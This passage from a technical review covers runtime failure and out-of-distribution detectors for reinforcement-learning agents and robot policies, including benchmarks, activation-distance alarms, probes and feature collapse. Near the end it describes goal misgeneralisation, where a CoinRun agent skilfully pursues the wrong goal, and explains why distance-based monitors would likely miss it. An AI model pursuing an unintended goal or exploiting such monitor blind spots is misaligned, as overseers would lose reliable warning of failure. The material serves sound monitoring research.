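A stuck control can be just as hard to notice at first. If the agent commands the left engine but the right engine fires, the lander ends up in a position it could have reached normally by firing the right engine, so its position alone doesn't reveal the fault. But over time, the wrong actions carry the lander into unusual positions, which distance can detect. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.889 for this fault, and its first alarm came after 32 steps on average. A method that estimates how common each state is in normal flights did slightly better, with an AUROC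 of 0.919. Mittag and colleagues caution that this kind of detector responds to the later consequences of the fault and doesn't identify the fault itself.

A detector can also check whether each state follows plausibly from the previous state and action. PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, consists of several networks trained on normal flights to predict the next state. Each network produces several candidate predictions, and the anomaly score is the error of the closest prediction. PEDM had the highest mean AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench, 0.874, but reached only 0.697 on delayed observations.

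PEDM's alarm was also slow. It went off 272 steps after the fault on average, when only 334 steps remained in the episode. The threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal flights, so most abnormal scores were higher than their matched normal scores but didn't reach it. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still raise the alarm late.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

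OOD-RL-Bench used a single trained agent in one environment. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. They set the severity levels of the faults before running any detector, so they couldn't choose levels that favoured one method. Four faults met their criteria in every environment: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck control.

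The table shows averages over these four faults, with matched times. The false-positive rate uses a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal states, and the delay uses a threshold that about 5% of normal states exceed.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
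| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

DEXTER summarises each sensor's recent readings with a large set of time-series statistics and looks for outliers among them. ACTI, the new method, trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict backwards. Its score measures how far the difference between the two models' likelihoods is from the normal value at that time step, averaged over the last 20 steps. The backward model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it.

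Checking transitions instead of states explains only part of the gap between 0.827 and 0.958. ACTI also averages over 20 steps and corrects for the time step, while the plain Mahalanobis detector does neither. At the middle severity level, averaging alone raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. The study also tested a Mahalanobis detector on the combined state and action with both refinements, which had a mean AUROC of 0.862. It scored higher than the plain version on Acrobot, a pendulum with two joints (0.871 against 0.645), but lower on LunarLander (0.683 against 0.753).

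The plain detector's scores ranged from 0.645 on Acrobot to 0.959 on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. ACTI scored 0.951 and 0.988 on the same two environments. The shape of the data may partly explain why the plain detector's scores varied so much. Acrobot's state gives the sine and cosine of each joint angle, which always lie on a circle. A fault that sets both to zero puts the state at the circle's centre, which no real joint position can produce but which can still be close to the training mean, as in the earlier example of a ring.

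The delays are less impressive than they look. If 5% of normal states set off the alarm, a normal episode of 1,000 steps has about 50 false alarms. If these were independent, a detector that didn't respond to the fault at all would still raise its first alarm after about 20 steps. False alarms tend to cluster, which lengthens this delay, but some of the early alarms in the table are probably due to chance.

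Scores also depend heavily on which faults are tested. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced tests with corrupted observations and altered physics. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) adapted such tests by changing gravity, wind and other physical parameters and disturbing the agent's actions. On LunarLander, PEDM's AUROC was 0.648 in these adapted tests, against 0.885 in the six-environment study, and DEXTER's was 0.657, against 0.907. The 2025 paper's own detector, which learns to reconstruct each next state given the previous one, scored 0.762.

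Some of their changes may have been too small to matter. The agent trained with a gravity of −10, and the test values ranged from −0.1 to −12. A flight at −9.9 would count as abnormal even if the agent landed perfectly. In a separate test, Prashant and colleagues left the environment unchanged and checked whether detectors could pick out states the agent had rarely seen in training, such as very fast flight. Their detector scored 0.852 on this test, which comes closer to measuring unfamiliarity but doesn't measure whether the agent did badly in those states.

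### From state vectors to activations

Both benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues apply their detectors to the environment's state rather than to an agent's activations. In LunarLander and four of the other environments, the state is a vector of positions, angles, speeds and similar quantities. In the remaining one, a simplified Breakout, it consists of 1,600 binary values, which a fixed random projection turns into 128 numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the inputs, with random weights that don't depend on the agent's training. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.797 there, but it measured how unusual the pictures were, not how the agent's network represented them.

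Matched-time evaluation works equally well for activations. Like distance on the state vector, distance on activations fails to detect delayed observations. A network without memory produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input, so if every delayed reading also occurs in normal flight, no distance computed from a single state's activations can reveal the delay. In the six-environment study, Mahalanobis distance on the state vector had an AUROC of 0.504 for delayed LunarLander readings. The same detector on the last hidden layer should do no better.

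The other scores don't apply to activation distance, because a network can amplify small differences in its input and suppress large ones. If a sensor has no effect on the activations, activation distance will miss a fault in that sensor, even one that is obvious in the state vector. This would lower its AUROC in a detection benchmark but help it predict lost reward, since the fault can't change what the agent does.

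Mittag and colleagues have released their LunarLander agent, so it would be easy to compare the state vector directly with the agent's last hidden layer by applying the same Mahalanobis detector to both, with the same faults and matched times.

### Scoring an alarm by the reward it saves

To connect either distance with lost reward, the researcher would also need faults that can reduce the agent's reward. Three of the four faults in the main six-environment comparison alter a recording after the episode has finished. The agent never received the altered readings, so it acted exactly as in the normal episode and lost no reward. A perfect AUROC on these faults is evidence that a detector recognises corrupted data, but not that it predicts failure. The severity levels also reflect how much the data changed, not how much the return fell.

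Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, present a test that does depend on reward. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench, a trained agent faces unfamiliar tasks and can hand control to an expert at any step, then take it back. Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty of α × R̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a number between 0 and 1.

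Suppose the expert earns a reward of 10 in an episode of 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1, and α is 0.5. Each step of help then subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The agent earns 4 alone and 10 − 5 = 5 with help at every step. An alarm that calls the expert for the 30 most important steps might raise the reward to 9, which leaves 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 after the deduction. An alarm that calls the expert for 30 steps the agent would have handled well leaves only 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, however abnormal those states were. The benchmark repeats the calculation for several values of α and summarises the results as the area under the curve of return against α.

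A hand-over rule needs a threshold or other settings, and the expert isn't available during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore choose the settings by simulating hand-overs on the training tasks. The fully trained agent stands in for the expert, and a copy with less training stands in for the agent that needs help. They can then select a rule by the reward it produces instead of by a nominal false-alarm rate, but they need some knowledge of how badly the agent does on the test tasks.

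Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including Procgen games, using a benchmark that supports out-of-distribution detection among other approaches. No method was consistently the best, and a substantial gap remained between the methods' rules and the best possible ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the simplicity of the rules. A low score for a distance-based alarm could therefore mean that the distance is uninformative, or that a simple threshold makes poor use of it.

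Hand-over rules in YRC-Bench can use both the observation and the agent's internal activations. A researcher could therefore test the same simple rule with an input distance and with an activation distance, and compare how much reward loss each one prevents.

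## Activation distance as a warning of failure in robots and physical control

In studies of robot monitoring, researchers compute a score while the robot works and check whether the score separates failed attempts at a task from successful ones. Task completion is an outcome closer to the diagnostic hypothesis than injected faults are.

Nearly all of these robots, however, learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. Their networks learned to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations and never received a reward, so the results apply to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy. Distance may also predict failure better in these robots than in reinforcement learning agents. Demonstrations mostly show the task done well, so a robot that is far from all of them is probably no longer acting competently. A reinforcement learning agent's training states include many from early exploration,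 when it played badly, so it may be failing even when it is close to them.

### Distance and plan disagreement

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure alarm for two of them, X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion). Both learned by imitation, ending with fine-tuning on demonstrations. The model plans a sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the model plans again from new camera images.

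One of the alarm's two signals is a Mahalanobis distance in the last layer before the output. This layer has a separate activation vector for each movement in the plan. The team computed a mean and covariance for each position s in the plan from the fine-tuning data, and the score of an observation o is the largest of the squared distances:

score(o) = max over s of D²_s(o)

A single mean and covariance for all positions worked much worse. According to Seligmann and colleagues, the activations can differ between positions in ways that the output layer discards and that therefore don't affect the movements.

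Both models build their plans from random noise, so the same picture can produce different activations. The team therefore always measured distance with one fixed draw of noise, though the choice of draw could still matter. In one kitchen task, the distance score for π0.5 averaged 0.62 over three draws, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

The other signal is the disagreement between successive plans where they overlap. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm along one axis over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The plans differ by 1 cm on average and the new plan covers 2 cm, so the disagreement is 1/2 = 0.5. Dividing by the distance covered makes the same difference count for more in slow, precise movements. Robots also change their plans during successful attempts, so the alarm uses a running average in which each new value has a weight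 of one tenth. The alarm goes off if either the distance or the disagreement exceeds its threshold.

The team tested the alarm on about 80 attempts per model in each of six real-world tasks. Blocks and Stack T require precise movement, Kitchen and Drawer have many stages, the demonstrations for Cups solve the task in different ways, and Mixer depends on the written instruction. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that signal real failures, and recall is the share of failures that set off the alarm.

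| Task | X-VLA: distance | X-VLA: disagreement | X-VLA: both | π0.5: distance | π0.5: disagreement | π0.5: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
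| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A perfect warning signal scores 1, but a random one scores the share of attempts that failed, not 0.5. Judging by the reported accuracies, about three quarters of X-VLA's attempts in Stack T failed, so its score of 0.97 is less impressive than it would be if chance were 0.5.

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of distance and disagreement is reliable across tasks, but the averages don't support this well. For X-VLA, disagreement alone and the combination both average about 0.94, against 0.91 for distance alone. For π0.5, adding distance to disagreement lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.77, and distance alone averaged 0.72. Drawer was the only task in which distance clearly beat disagreement for both models.

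Adding distance to disagreement can make the alarm come earlier. The study also used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that perturbs familiar tasks, and measured the fraction of an episode that passes before the alarm, counting a missed failure as the whole episode. Averaged over thresholds, this fraction fell from 0.27 with disagreement alone to 0.18 with both signals for X-VLA, but did not improve for π0.5 (0.46 and 0.47).

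Distance tended to be the better signal of failure when the robot retried an action endlessly or fell back on default movements, while disagreement tended to be better when the robot moved jerkily. An endless retry is a failure already under way, so the failure may cause the large distance, as it may have in Amidar. The alarm can miss failures in which both signals stay normal, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Ignoring an instruction may be a case of conflation.

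A usable alarm also needs a threshold, and distance performed inconsistently once one was set. The team set thresholds from 20 successful attempts with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few attempts, the conformal rule puts the threshold at the largest of the 20 scores, so a single unusual success can raise it substantially. Distance detected all of X-VLA's failures in Kitchen but only 7% of those in Blocks, despite its respectable score of 0.83 in the table. For π0.5, it detected 3% of failures in Blocks and 1% in Kitchen.

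A better metric might not help much. Seligmann and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with two learned novelty measures, applied to the same activations. Averaged over the six tasks, the two measures scored 0.92 and 0.90 for X-VLA and 0.73 and 0.76 for π0.5, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance.

### Unfamiliar attempts that succeed

A good failure alarm should stay silent when a robot succeeds in changed conditions. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested this with imitation-trained policies on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They changed the block sizes, the target position or the rope's initial shape, and some of the altered attempts still succeeded.

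The plain distance method in their comparison reduces the output of the policy's image encoder to principal components, sorts the states from successful attempts into clusters, and measures how far a new state is from the nearest cluster centre. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes, was 0.61 over the five tasks, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged about 98% of the failures, but also 76% of the successes. In stacking, its balanced accuracy was 0.75, the highest of the seven methods, but in chair pushing it was 0.50.

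Römer and colleagues proposed two other scores:

- Random network distillation measures novelty with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful attempts. The prediction error tends to be large for unfamiliar inputs. The balanced accuracy was 0.67.
- Action entropy measures how widely the policy's plans scatter when it plans repeatedly from the same observation. The balanced accuracy was 0.74.

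An alarm that required both scores to be high reached 0.78. It caught about 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successes. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, as in VLA-FAIL, the same kind of threshold flagged 95% of successes. The policy could evidently handle many of the states that looked novel. None of the methods was trained on examples of failure, so this study compares distance with other measures of novelty and uncertainty, not with a trained failure detector.

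Römer and colleagues also found that attempt length biases many such tests. Adding up a score over the whole attempt can raise accuracy, but mainly because failed attempts last longer and so accumulate higher totals. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes a monitor that adds up Mahalanobis distances in the policy's encoder and raises a warning when the total passes a threshold. Mahalanobis distance was the most stable of the distances tried, but the longer duration of failed attempts could also inflate this monitor's accuracy.

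Using the highest score of an attempt instead of the total doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the score is random noise, drawn independently at each step, and failed attempts last 300 steps while successful ones last 100. If we compare one failed attempt with one successful attempt, the highest of their 400 values has a 75% chance of coming from the failed one, so the AUROC is 0.75 even though the score contains no information about what the robot is doing.

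### Trained probes and new tasks

A probe is a small network that learns to predict something from another network's activations. *SAFE* (2025) describes probes that predict task failure for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, three vision-language-action models that learned by imitation. It trains the probes on successful and failed attempts, then tests them on tasks outside their training data. The premise is that the activations contain information about success and failure that is similar across tasks. Such a probe can learn to disregard unfamiliar but harmless activations, whereas a distance treats any departure from the reference set as a possible sign of failure.

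Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* against predicting failure from deep activations. They say these activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a probe overfits to the tasks in its training data. They instead use the model's output to measure how much successive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are. A network with about 24,000 parameters combines these two measures with the time step and the task description to estimate the probability of failure.

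They compared their method with one of the *SAFE* probes and with a nearest-neighbour score based on the angle between activation vectors. The robot models again learned by imitation. Each cell gives two AUROCs, the first on tasks from the probe's training data and the second on new tasks, both computed from only the first quarter of each attempt.

| Robot model and benchmark | Nearest neighbours | *SAFE* probe | ActProbe |
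|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.689 → 0.572 | 0.773 → 0.589 | 0.801 → 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.721 → 0.420 | 0.809 → 0.679 | 0.763 → 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.655 → 0.703 | 0.742 → 0.615 | 0.774 → 0.763 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.563 → 0.444 | 0.737 → 0.710 | 0.700 → 0.738 |

The nearest-neighbour score averages 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.53 on new ones, which is close to chance. This drop would be expected if everything in a new task is far from the reference set, whether or not the robot is succeeding. The *SAFE* probe scores about 0.11 higher in both cases, and ActProbe drops only from 0.76 to 0.74. With GR00T, however, the nearest-neighbour score improved on new tasks and beat the *SAFE* probe there. Huang and colleagues also report that simple distances did well on a few benchmarks in the original *SAFE* study.

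The drops are consistent with the objection but don't establish it. New tasks can differ in how they go wrong as well as in how they look, and the tests included only three new tasks in LIBERO and seven in RoboCasa. A direct test would change the background while the robot did the same task, and measure how much each score changed in attempts that still succeeded. The objection also matters less for an alarm like VLA-FAIL, whose reference set comes from the data used to fine-tune the model.

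ActProbe's advantage may come partly from the length of the attempts. ActProbe takes the time step as an input, and if failed attempts last longer, their first quarter reaches later time steps.

None of the methods worked in the test on a real robot. The GR00T model made 12 attempts at each of two picking tasks, and the detectors then classified the recordings. ActProbe classified 11 of the 24 attempts correctly, the *SAFE* probe 5, and a single-plan disagreement score 1, all below the 12 expected on average from random guessing.

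Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T on one simulated task with reinforcement learning (PPO). When their detector stopped attempts it flagged as likely to fail, training reached the same success rate in 2.9 times fewer steps. The detector made its predictions from planned movements, so this result is not evidence about distance between activations.

### Sparse features and the moment of failure

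Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained a monitor that can also indicate what went wrong. Its inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of directions, called features. The autoencoder for OpenVLA had 16,384 features, with about 40 to 50 active at a time. The team kept the features that reliably matched a describable event, such as the gripper being about to close, in recordings that had not been used to name them.

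The monitor is a classifier trained on examples of success and failure, rather than a distance measure. Its inputs are which named features are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. Its scores therefore measure whether the activations contain information about failure, not whether unfamiliar activations imply failure.

Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a monitor trained in the same way on the full activations. All three robot models learned by imitation. The table gives the AUROC for each.

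| Robot model | Tasks | Full activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | LIBERO Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated | Four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated | Lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated | Pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
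| π0.5, real robot | Pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot | Stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Detection is nearly perfect in some simulations but weak in others. On the real robot, the 95% intervals for the sparse features run from 0.44 to 0.95 on the stove task and from 0.33 to 0.86 on the cup task, so both include chance. The best of the variants specified in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70, but these figures are optimistic because the best was chosen after seeing the results.

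Much of the difference seems to depend on how much of the failure the monitor's data includes. In the OpenVLA recordings, failed attempts ran to the time limit, and about 65% of their frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9–14% of the frames came after the failure began. The small number of robot attempts is a less likely explanation, because the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when the team cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts.

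The LingBot-VLA scores fit this explanation. They cover only the opening frames, so that the length of an attempt cannot reveal its outcome. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, later than the frames the monitor was given. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor therefore mostly recognises failures that have already begun. For π0.5 in simulation, the typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the monitor on full activations.

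For OpenVLA, 7–21% of the alarms from a combined version of the sparse monitor went off before the failure began, as did 29–38% of those from the full-activation monitor on Spatial and Object. Ahmed and colleagues regard such alarms as reactions to early differences between attempts, not as signs of failure. But some may be early warnings. Unless the robot drops something first, Ahmed and colleagues date a failure from the time by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached, and the robot could have been off course for a while by then.

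The team also tested whether the features influence the robot's movements. In OpenVLA, holding one feature at a high value made the arm move in the expected direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, a feature that predicted movement in one direction reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6% when held high. A feature can therefore reliably predict a movement even if raising its value doesn't produce that movement.

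### A particle accelerator that could switch controllers

Saxena and Scheinker trained their accelerator controller by reinforcement learning, unlike the robot policies above. They used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and kept every magnet in the simulation in a fixed place. In the test, they moved one magnet along the beamline by up to a metre. The beam became jagged, with wide swings that could hit the pipe wall, and the Mahalanobis values rose from the usual 2–4 to about 5–6.

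Saxena and Scheinker propose using this distance to choose between two controllers. The trained agent sets the magnets while the distance is below a threshold, and a method called extremum seeking takes over when it is above. Extremum seeking makes small adjustments and follows the ones that improve the measured beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator, so it can adapt when a magnet moves, but it can be slow with 22 magnets to tune and may settle on a poor solution.

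The distance comes from a separate autoencoder, not from the agent's own layers, so the agent might still respond well to a beam with a large distance. The evidence is also limited to the movement of one magnet, recorded in 128 beam profiles.

Saxena and Scheinker did not measure how well the switching works, and they leave tests of the complete system to future work. They associate the distorted beams with low reward but do not report how the agent's reward changes as the magnet moves. They could calculate this from their existing profiles, because the reward depends only on the width, smoothness and final shape of the beam. An operator with the same measurements could also watch the reward directly. The distance would therefore be useful as an alarm only if it rose before the reward fell, or if it were better than the current reward at predicting when extremum seeking would outperform the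 agent.

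## Cases where distance and failure come apart

In the robot studies, distance alarms missed some failures and went off during many successful attempts. Both errors can occur in a Q-network with just two activations, h₁ and h₂, and two actions:

Q₁ = h₁

Q₂ = 1 − h₁

| State | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Distance from the training state | Q₁ | Q₂ | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training state | (0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
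| Test state A | (0.6, 5) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Test state B | (0.45, 0) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2 |

State A is 33 times as far from the training state as state B. But h₂ has no effect on either Q-value, so the agent takes the same action in A as in the training state. In B, a small drop in h₁ changes the action.

The earlier condition for when a Q-network keeps its action used only the length of the shift, but the direction matters too. Suppose the agent takes action a in a training state s, and a new state s′ moves the activations by Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s). The Q-value of another action b then gains (w_b − w_a) · Δ on the Q-value of a. The agent switches if this gain is larger than the lead that a had in the training state:

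switch score = max over b of (w_b − w_a) · Δ / [Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, b)]

A score above 1 means the action changes. In the example, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0), and action 1 leads by 0.2. The score is 0/0.2 = 0 for A and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for B, so only B changes the action. A distance can therefore predict a change in behaviour only if it weights each direction by how strongly the policy responds to it. If several layers follow the measured one, the gradient of the Q-values can replace the weights, at least for small shifts.

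Mahalanobis distance also weights directions, but by the variance of the training data. Suppose the training state is at the mean. If the standard deviations of h₁ and h₂ are 0.1 and 5, A is 1 standard deviation away and B is 1.5, which is the right order. If they are 0.3 and 0.5, A is 10 standard deviations away and B only 0.5, so the order is wrong even though the policy is the same.

Even a perfect switch score would predict only the agent's action, not its reward. For example, if h₂ rises when a pit opens in front of the agent, keeping the old action in A could be fatal, while the new action in B might be the right one.

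Most directions in a larger network resemble h₂. With 512 activations, five actions and a linear output layer, the choice of action depends on at most four independent directions, one for each difference between two actions' weights. A shift of any length in the other 508 directions can't change the action. A shift of length 5 in a random direction would typically have a component of only about 0.44 in the four directions that affect the choice. But real shifts aren't random, and training may well make the network vary most in directions that affect its output.

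Small edits to a trained agent's activations can have large effects on its behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. A layer about halfway through its network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, and 11 of them track the cheese's position. Setting a single activation in one of these 11 channels to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. If that activation was near zero before the edit, the edit has a Euclidean length of about 5.5. A shift of the same length spread evenly over all 32,768 activations would change each by only about 0.03.

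Mini and colleagues also replaced the activations in all 11 channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the content of a shift matters, but the replacements with a different cheese position may also have moved the activations further, and they don't report those distances. Random shifts of matched length would separate the two explanations.

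### New inputs that land on familiar activations

A network can also conflate training data with inputs that look nothing like it. Image classification researchers call this feature collapse. For example, a classifier that separates two classes by their horizontal position can discard the vertical position. An input far above both classes then gets the same activations as a training example, so its distance to the reference set is zero.

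The problem matters most for methods that depend on distance, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain. They studied networks whose output layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training data. Here the distance is between activations. Once such a model fits its data well, the part of the training objective that can still fall is

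log det(K + σ²I)

where K contains the similarity of each pair of training examples and σ² is the noise. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². With σ² = 0.1, it falls from 1.21 when k = 0 to 0.40 when k = 0.9. Training can therefore improve the objective by moving activations closer together, whether or not the inputs are alike.

The proposed remedy is to make the network preserve distances, at least roughly. A bi-Lipschitz network satisfies

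c₁ · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ c₂ · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, with c₁ above zero. The upper limit is ordinary Lipschitz continuity, and the lower limit rules out collapse.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to preserve distances between inputs by using residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far g can stretch distances. If g changes by at most half as much as its input, then x + g(x) preserves at least half of every distance. But the guaranteed fraction halves with each block, so ten such blocks are only guaranteed to preserve about a thousandth of each distance.

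The improvement was large in an experiment where networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had to detect pictures of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of Gaussian-process output.

| Output method | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL did no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. But the constrained and unconstrained networks had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. GPDNN did far better than SV-DKL on the same kind of unconstrained network, so the score also depends heavily on the output method.

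Later work casts doubt on the explanation more than on the results. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a network that reduces the resolution of its input can't be bi-Lipschitz. Each reduction discards fine detail, so two images that differ only in that detail can produce the same activations. Under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the images, which may be why the method works. The paper also notes that looser limits on how much the network can stretch distances usually work better in practice, although the theory requires tight ones.

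*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) also argue against tight limits on the Lipschitz constant, on the grounds that a small constant keeps a function's outputs close to their mean and so increases collapse. But closeness to the mean doesn't by itself show collapse, because shrinking all activations by a factor of ten also brings them closer to their mean without changing any relative distance. The 2022 paper has a more useful result in a toy example where two networks both classify about 99% of points correctly, although one has collapsed activations, so accuracy can't reveal the collapse.

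Some feature collapse may be a normal result of training. In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class tend to converge on nearly identical activations in the last hidden layer, and sometimes in earlier layers too. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses measures of this convergence to assess feature collapse, and proposes an uncertainty method for classifiers that needs no retraining. Such a method would suit the diagnosis of a finished agent, but it was tested only on classifiers and toy data, not on reinforcement learning agents.

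The remedy may also suit agents poorly. The standard Atari network reduces 28,224 inputs to 512 activations, so some different inputs must share a representation. Preserving distances between pictures also preserves irrelevant differences. In the earlier example, a new background changed the picture by 50 units and a moved ball changed it by 1. With c₁ = 0.1, the background must move the representation by at least 5, but the ball need only move it by 0.1. The network would conflate fewer states, but a distance alarm would go off at every new background.

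### Familiar states with untried actions

An agent can fail in a state from its own training data. Suppose the best action in some state is to move right, with a value of 0.81, and the training data contain hardly any attempts to move up from there. If the network overestimates the value of moving up as 0.9, the agent will move up. The state's distance is still zero, because the state is in the reference set. Representation distance is computed from states alone, so it doesn't reflect which actions the agent has tried in them.

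In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained deep Q-networks in pairs and found errors that seem to be of this kind. In each pair, an active agent played the game, while a passive agent learned from the same batches of data in the same order but never chose an action during training. The passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, on average across 57 Atari games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for the others.

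A second experiment rules out an unlucky start as the cause of the failure. Ostrovski and colleagues copied a well-trained agent, stopped training the original, and kept training the copy on the original's play. The copy started with a nearly optimal policy and data from that same policy, but its score soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

They attribute this to over-generalisation, meaning that the network wrongly extends values from common state–action pairs to rare ones. Several results support them:

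- Giving the passive agent the active agent's learning targets stopped the overestimation but closed only a small part of the gap in score.
- The collapse also occurred when the copy simply learned to predict recorded returns.
- Training the passive agent more on the same data made it worse.
- When 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

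The evidence for over-generalisation is indirect, because Ostrovski and colleagues didn't measure how far updates to one state–action pair spread to others. They also didn't measure representation distance. The first mistake would probably happen at a small distance, and larger distances would follow as the mistake carries the passive agent into states the active agent never visited. An alarm based on distance would then go off only after the failure had begun.

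Overestimating the value of an action is mainly a problem for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. An agent that trains on its own play will try the action, get less reward than it predicted and correct the estimate.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also perform skilfully in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Under their formal definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and its behaviour is more probable under a model of reward-seeking agents than under a model of arbitrary policies.

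The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

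Agents lose less reward than the videos of them jumping over coins suggest. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the standard agent was plausibly only better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that just moves right often hits the coin by accident, so a low return in a single level isn't a reliable label for a wrong goal.

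Distance is likely to miss this failure. The coin occupies few pixels, and in training it was always next to the final wall, so the network could choose good actions without representing the coin separately. A state with a coin in the middle of the level might therefore have nearly ordinary activations. The first state with unusual activations might come at the end of the level, where the agent stands at the wall and there is no coin.

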